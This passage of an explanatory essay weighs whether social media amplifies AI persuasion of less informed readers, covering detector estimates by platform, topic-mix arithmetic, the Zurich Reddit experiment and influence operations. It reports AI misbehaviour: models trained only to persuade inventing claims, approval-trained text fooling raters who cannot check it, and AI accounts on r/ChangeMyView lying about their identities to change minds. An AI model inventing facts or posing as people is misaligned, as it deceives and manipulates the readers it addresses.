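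A newer experiment suggests that people's preferences can be a poor guide to what helps them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,277 people to judge whether short texts were by a human or an AI. Most of them also saw hints from a language model about what to look for. Without hints, people were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Hints from a model trained on 18,891 human preferences between hints weren't especially misleading, but they hardly helped, and neither did hints from four other methods, with accuracy between 51% and 55%. Training the model to produce hints that would lead people to the right answer raised accuracy to 64%.

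Developers can also reward a model for persuasion itself, which seems riskier. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for how far they changed a receiver's belief. In one test, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. Models trained against a stubborn receiver invented more than those trained against a neutral one.

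If approval training rewards whatever convinces raters who can't check an answer, the resulting text should be most persuasive to readers who can't check it either. This is probably the best argument that AI's advantage is larger among less informed readers, but it is an inference. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators with different levels of ability. Developers can also hire specialists as raters or reward answers that a computer can check. A direct test would be to train one model on the approval of toxicologists and another on the approval of laypeople, then compare how well each persuades readers with and without a background in chemistry.

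## Social media and exposure to unfamiliar topics

The argument by Li and colleagues that social media amplifies AI's power over less informed people seems to run as follows:

1. Social media feeds show people many different topics.
2. People know little about most of these topics.
3. AI writes some of the posts.
4. AI text has a larger lead over human text among people who know little about the topic.
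5. Social media therefore increases AI's influence on what people believe.

The conclusion is plausible if the first four statements are true, but the increase could still be tiny. Its size depends on how many AI posts people read and whether those posts cover the topics they know least about.

### How unfamiliar the topics are

Social media feeds cover many topics, but so do newspapers. Social media would make things worse only if people read about more unfamiliar topics there than they would elsewhere. They may not, because platforms choose posts partly by what each user has looked at before. A chemist's feed, for example, probably contains more chemistry than her newspaper does.

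People's public questions give some idea of what they don't know. On X, users can tag the AI assistant Grok under any post, and it replies publicly. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 38% concerned politics, 36% entertainment, 22% science, 22% the economy and 9% health, with some exchanges counted under several topics. The user wanted information in 37% of cases, a fact-check in 18%, and help understanding a post in 4%.

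So people come across posts they can't follow or judge, on a wide range of subjects. But these are only the cases where someone noticed the problem and asked about it, so they don't show how much of a typical feed is unfamiliar.

People may often not notice how little they know about a topic they see on social media. In an experiment reported in 2019 by the political scientist Nicolas Anspach and colleagues, some people learned a little from previews of news articles in a Facebook feed, but those who read only the previews were overconfident about how much they knew. Someone who has seen three headlines about a chemical leak may feel informed enough not to look anything up.

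### How many posts AI writes

Researchers estimate the AI-written share of posts with detectors, programs trained to tell AI text from human text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran one on about 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024. Two companies that sell detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, have published newer figures, based on posts that users of their browser extensions scanned while scrolling. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports on about a million posts for Pangram, and The Decoder gives Pangram's results by post length. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports GPTZero's figures for July to October 2026.

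The table shows the percentage of posts that each detector classed as AI-written. The 2024 figures are for July on Reddit and for the autumn on Medium and Quora.

| Platform | 2024 | Pangram 2026, 50–250 words | Pangram 2026, over 250 words | GPTZero 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | – | 30 | 41 | 42 |
| Medium | 37 | 28 | 31 | – |
| Facebook | – | – | – | 25 |
| Quora | 20 | – | – | – |
| X | – | 9 | 29 | 13 |
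| Substack | – | 12 | 10 | – |
| Reddit | 2.5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| YouTube | – | – | – | 5 |

On Quora, the share peaked at 39% in August 2023 and had fallen to about 20% by the autumn of 2024.

Detectors make mistakes, which matter most where AI text is rare. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of human posts and correctly flags a share $s$ of AI posts, then

$$\text{true AI share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

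On Reddit, the detector used by Sun and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.7% of human posts. If it caught 98% of AI posts, the 2.45% of posts it flagged in July 2024 implies that only about 0.8% were AI-written. On Medium, the same correction hardly changes the 37% figure.

According to PPC Land, Pangram says its detector mislabels human text as AI-written only 0.01% of the time. If that is right, these false alarms add almost nothing to its figures, and the detector is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text. A detector also can't show whether AI supplied the ideas or only polished a person's draft.

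A bigger problem is that Pangram's data come only from people who installed an AI detector in their browser and agreed to share them, and these people aren't typical users. Its overall figure of 13.8% also depends heavily on which sites they visit, since LinkedIn and Reddit together made up about 70% of the posts. Pangram left out everything under 50 words, which excludes many of the posts and comments people see. Both companies also benefit commercially if AI text seems common. Still, they broadly agree that LinkedIn has by far the most AI text and Reddit very little.

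AI text is also common outside social media. The Pew Research Center sampled web pages in July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship on 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. A person who gave up social media and read websites instead might therefore encounter just as much AI text.

### Who reads the AI-written posts

A lack of knowledge can increase AI's influence only if people see AI posts on topics they know little about. But AI text seems to be most common where readers are fairly likely to know the subject.

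Many users of LinkedIn, a professional network, read about their own line of work. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on nearly a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They compared the fifth of users whose posts looked most AI-written with the fifth whose posts looked least AI-written. The first group wrote more about jobs and employment (18.9% of their posts against 12.3%) and about science and technology (16.6% against 13.1%), and less about politics (1.6% against 5.9%). On Medium, Sun and colleagues found the highest AI shares in articles on technology and software development.

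Someone who follows a software blog probably knows something about software. If AI posts mostly reach readers like this, unfamiliar topics will add less to AI's influence than if the posts were spread evenly. But neither study measured what readers knew, and people may well read posts about topics they don't know, such as a recruiter reading about chemistry on LinkedIn.

AI's share of what people read on Reddit could be higher than its share of what is posted there. Spero found that AI wrote 11.6% of the posts that start discussions, while people wrote 98.1% of the replies, and more people may see an opening post than any one reply.

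Likes and comments are a rough measure of attention, and the evidence on them conflicts. On Medium, articles that looked AI-written got 69 likes on average, while human-written ones got 128. The gap remained when Sun and colleagues compared authors with similar numbers of followers. On LinkedIn, however, Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that each increase of 0.1 in the AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than a fully human-written one.

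The LinkedIn comparison better rules out differences between authors, such as popular writers using less AI. But AI itself may not be what attracts people. Longer text accounted for about 60% of the relationship between AI writing and engagement, and fewer links for another 34%. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for features like these, AI writing no longer had a significant relationship with total engagement. Reactions and comments also don't measure persuasion, since people comment on posts they disagree with, and the AI-assisted posts more often included requests for comments.

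### What a wider mix of topics adds

Suppose that people read every post and that a share $u$ of the posts is on unfamiliar topics. In the UK policy conversations, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The average lead would then be

$$\text{average lead} = 7.0u + 5.4(1 - u) = 5.4 + 1.6u$$

| Share of posts on unfamiliar topics (%) | Average AI lead (pp) | Compared with a half-unfamiliar feed |
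|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | −13% |
| 50 | 6.2 | – |
| 80 | 6.7 | +8% |
| 100 | 7.0 | +13% |

Raising the share of unfamiliar topics in what someone reads from 50% to 80% increases AI's average lead in persuasion by only about half a point, or 8%. Switching from entirely familiar to entirely unfamiliar topics would increase it by only 30%.

These leads come from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so the calculation illustrates the proportion and doesn't predict what happens in a feed. AI's lead with short texts was only about 1.4 points, so an 8% increase would add about a tenth of a point.

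The proportion could also be too low. The leads of 7.0 and 5.4 points are for people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of knowledge, and a person's knowledge probably differs more than that between their own field and a subject they have never heard of. If the gap between the leads were three times as large, with leads of 8.6 and 3.8 points, the same change in the feed would increase the average lead by 23%, from 6.2 to 7.6 points.

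Changes in exposure can be far larger. Someone who reads 100 posts a week reads five AI posts on a site where AI writes 5% of them and 42 on a site where it writes 42%, more than eight times as many. The effects of many posts won't simply add up, but an eightfold difference can have far more influence than an 8% one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also makes the point that, in digital persuasion generally, exposure can matter more than persuasiveness because it varies much more.

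How much influence AI posts add also depends on what they replace. An AI post that replaces a human post making the same case adds only the difference between their effects, but it adds its whole effect if the person would otherwise have read nothing on the subject. Among participants in the UK conversations who later answered a follow-up survey, the immediate effect was 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for human persuaders. The added influence would therefore be 5.6 points in the first case and 12.9 in the second, a far bigger difference than any change in the mix of topics could make.

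### Why the effect may be smaller in a feed

Social media posts are short, and AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited it to human message length and speed. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which AI conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages. A static message therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, but the researchers had paid participants to take part.

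People scroll past most of what they see in a feed, and they may be quickest to skip topics they don't follow. A post can't persuade someone who skips it, so showing people a wider range of topics could reduce AI's influence.

For example, suppose someone reads 60% of the posts on familiar topics and 20% of those on unfamiliar ones. The table shows how many of 100 AI posts in her feed she reads, and AI's total lead when each post is counted separately.

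| Posts on unfamiliar topics | Unfamiliar posts read | Familiar posts read | Average AI lead per post read (pp) | Sum of the leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 5.8 | 232 |
| 80 | 16 | 12 | 6.3 | 177 |

The lead per post is slightly larger in the second feed, but she reads 28 posts instead of 40, so the total lead falls by 24%. The reading rates are invented, but the example shows that the amplification argument depends on people paying attention to unfamiliar topics. The woman near the chemical plant would read about the leak because it concerns her tap water, but she might not read about a leak on another continent.

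Opposing posts can cancel each other out. If one AI post says a town's water is safe and another says it isn't, both may be persuasive but together leave a reader's opinion unchanged. AI would then change average opinion mainly when one side uses it more or better than the other. Experiments usually avoid this problem by exposing each person to only one persuader.

### Why the effect may be larger

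AI's persuasive effect in the UK conversations mostly faded within five to ten months, but a social media feed can repeat an argument, which may remind people of it before the effect fades. The researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, and they list this as a question for future work.

AI also makes it easy to post a lot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of automated attempts to comment within a few months. The number shows how much automated text people try to post, but it counts only blocked attempts, so it gives little indication of how much gets through.

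The link between AI use and how often people post is less clear among ordinary LinkedIn authors. Wu and colleagues found that authors who increased their use of AI posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period studied, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors who reduced their use also posted 4.5% more often. Some of the increase may therefore come from busy authors changing how they write rather than from AI making them more productive.

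Hidden authorship could matter more on social media than in most experiments because one operator can pose as many people. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that a missing "AI-generated" label probably makes little difference by itself, but testing a label can't measure the effect of many false identities. Li and colleagues describe earlier research in which social bots that spread similar opinions gave users the impression that a view was mainstream. If 20 accounts that appear to belong to local residents all say that the water is safe, a reader who can't check the chemistry may reasonably give weight to their number. One person with a language model could run all 20 accounts and make each sound different, unlike the repetitive bots of the past.

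This might be the most plausible way for social media to make AI more persuasive to people who know little about a topic. It could work even if no single post were better than a human one. But it would depend on deceiving readers about who is speaking, which most AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn probably don't do.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion by having AI accounts comment on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters can publicly acknowledge comments that change their minds.

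Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The people who argued with these accounts hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment and didn't know they were talking to AI, a serious breach of the usual ethical standards for research on people. The experiment drew a backlash after it became public in 2025, and the researchers dropped their plans to publish it.

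Since there is no published study, other researchers can't properly check the methods or the result. The comparison with human users also wasn't randomised, so the AI accounts may have replied to different posts, or replied sooner. The AI accounts could also invent life stories to suit their arguments, which honest users can't do, so the result combines the effect of the writing with the effect of lying.

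Linch contrasts the 98th percentile on Reddit with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile with the same kind of arguments, and suggests that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do. But the gap is hard to interpret, because OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments, while the Reddit figure is based on people who said they had changed their minds, and these two measures often disagree.

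The forum is also unusual because its members ask other people to challenge them and they read long replies carefully, unlike people scrolling through a feed. The reported result didn't separate people by how much they knew, so it doesn't show whether AI did best with the least informed.

### Influence operations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations, which try to sway the public while hiding who is behind them, now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. These conversations are closer than social media posts to the conditions in which AI has its largest lead over humans, but an operation's use of AI doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

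In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues published a study of a Russia-linked propaganda site that had started using AI to write its articles. The site then published more, and on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

AI seems to have increased the amount of propaganda on this site without making each article more convincing. The wider range of subjects partly fits the amplification argument, because readers have more chances to encounter unfamiliar topics. But the study compared articles from before and after the site adopted AI and did not compare readers by how much they knew.

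### Why laboratory effects are hard to find in the world

In 2026, researchers disagreed about why there is so little sign of AI influencing elections, sales or public opinion if it can out-persuade champion debaters.

Linch thinks AI is probably more persuasive in practice than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader. He accepts that AI beats professionals in experiments, but he considers those experiments contrived and gives more weight to how little impact AI persuasion seems to have had outside them. Simon accepts that the models are persuasive but argues that getting someone's attention is the harder part, and that changing an established view is harder still.

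The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the two sides define persuasion differently. Linch includes attracting attention, building relationships and influencing large numbers of people. An AI that wins 14-minute arguments but can't get anyone to start one is a mediocre persuader by his definition, though it could be better than any human by the narrower definition that experiments use.

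Simon's view fits the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which the subject often never came up. The cost of reaching people also reduces AI's advantage for campaigns. Simon cites an estimate that, including this cost, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest.

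The lack of visible effects is also only weak evidence that AI posts don't change public opinion. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would miss a one-point shift. Even if a poll detected a shift, there is no control group of people in the same country without AI posts. A very large effect would probably have been noticed, but a small one could exist without anyone being able to attribute it to AI.

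### Asking AI about an unfamiliar post

Social media also lets people ask about what they don't understand. Bobek and colleagues found that 80% of the requests to Grok they studied were replies in existing threads, usually to another person's post. They mention another 2026 study, by Mei and colleagues, which also found that people mostly used Grok to find information and check facts.

These exchanges are closer than ordinary posts to the conversations in which AI is clearly more persuasive than humans. However, 76.8% of the users asked Grok only once during the period. Its replies usually reached small audiences, so the person who asked was often the main person a reply could influence.

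Whether that is good for her depends on how accurate the answer is. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. The other answers weren't necessarily false, since an answer can differ from a fact-checker's verdict by being less definite. Newer versions of Grok may do better.

An answer to a simple question may contain arguments as well as information. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which five AI models answered everyday questions from Reddit. Without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones.

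Poungpeth and colleagues counted evidence and encouragement as persuasive techniques, so a good explanation of exposure limits would count even if it wasn't meant to change anyone's mind. Long replies also have more room for at least one technique than short comments do. The users in these conversations were simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

People can learn from such conversations. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people who discussed political issues with AI learned roughly as much as people who searched the internet themselves. The woman near the chemical plant might see a post about the leak, ask an AI what an exposure limit is, and be better able to judge the next post. AI's persuasive advantage over human-written text seems to be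 smaller among people who know more, so accurate answers could also make her slightly harder for AI to persuade.
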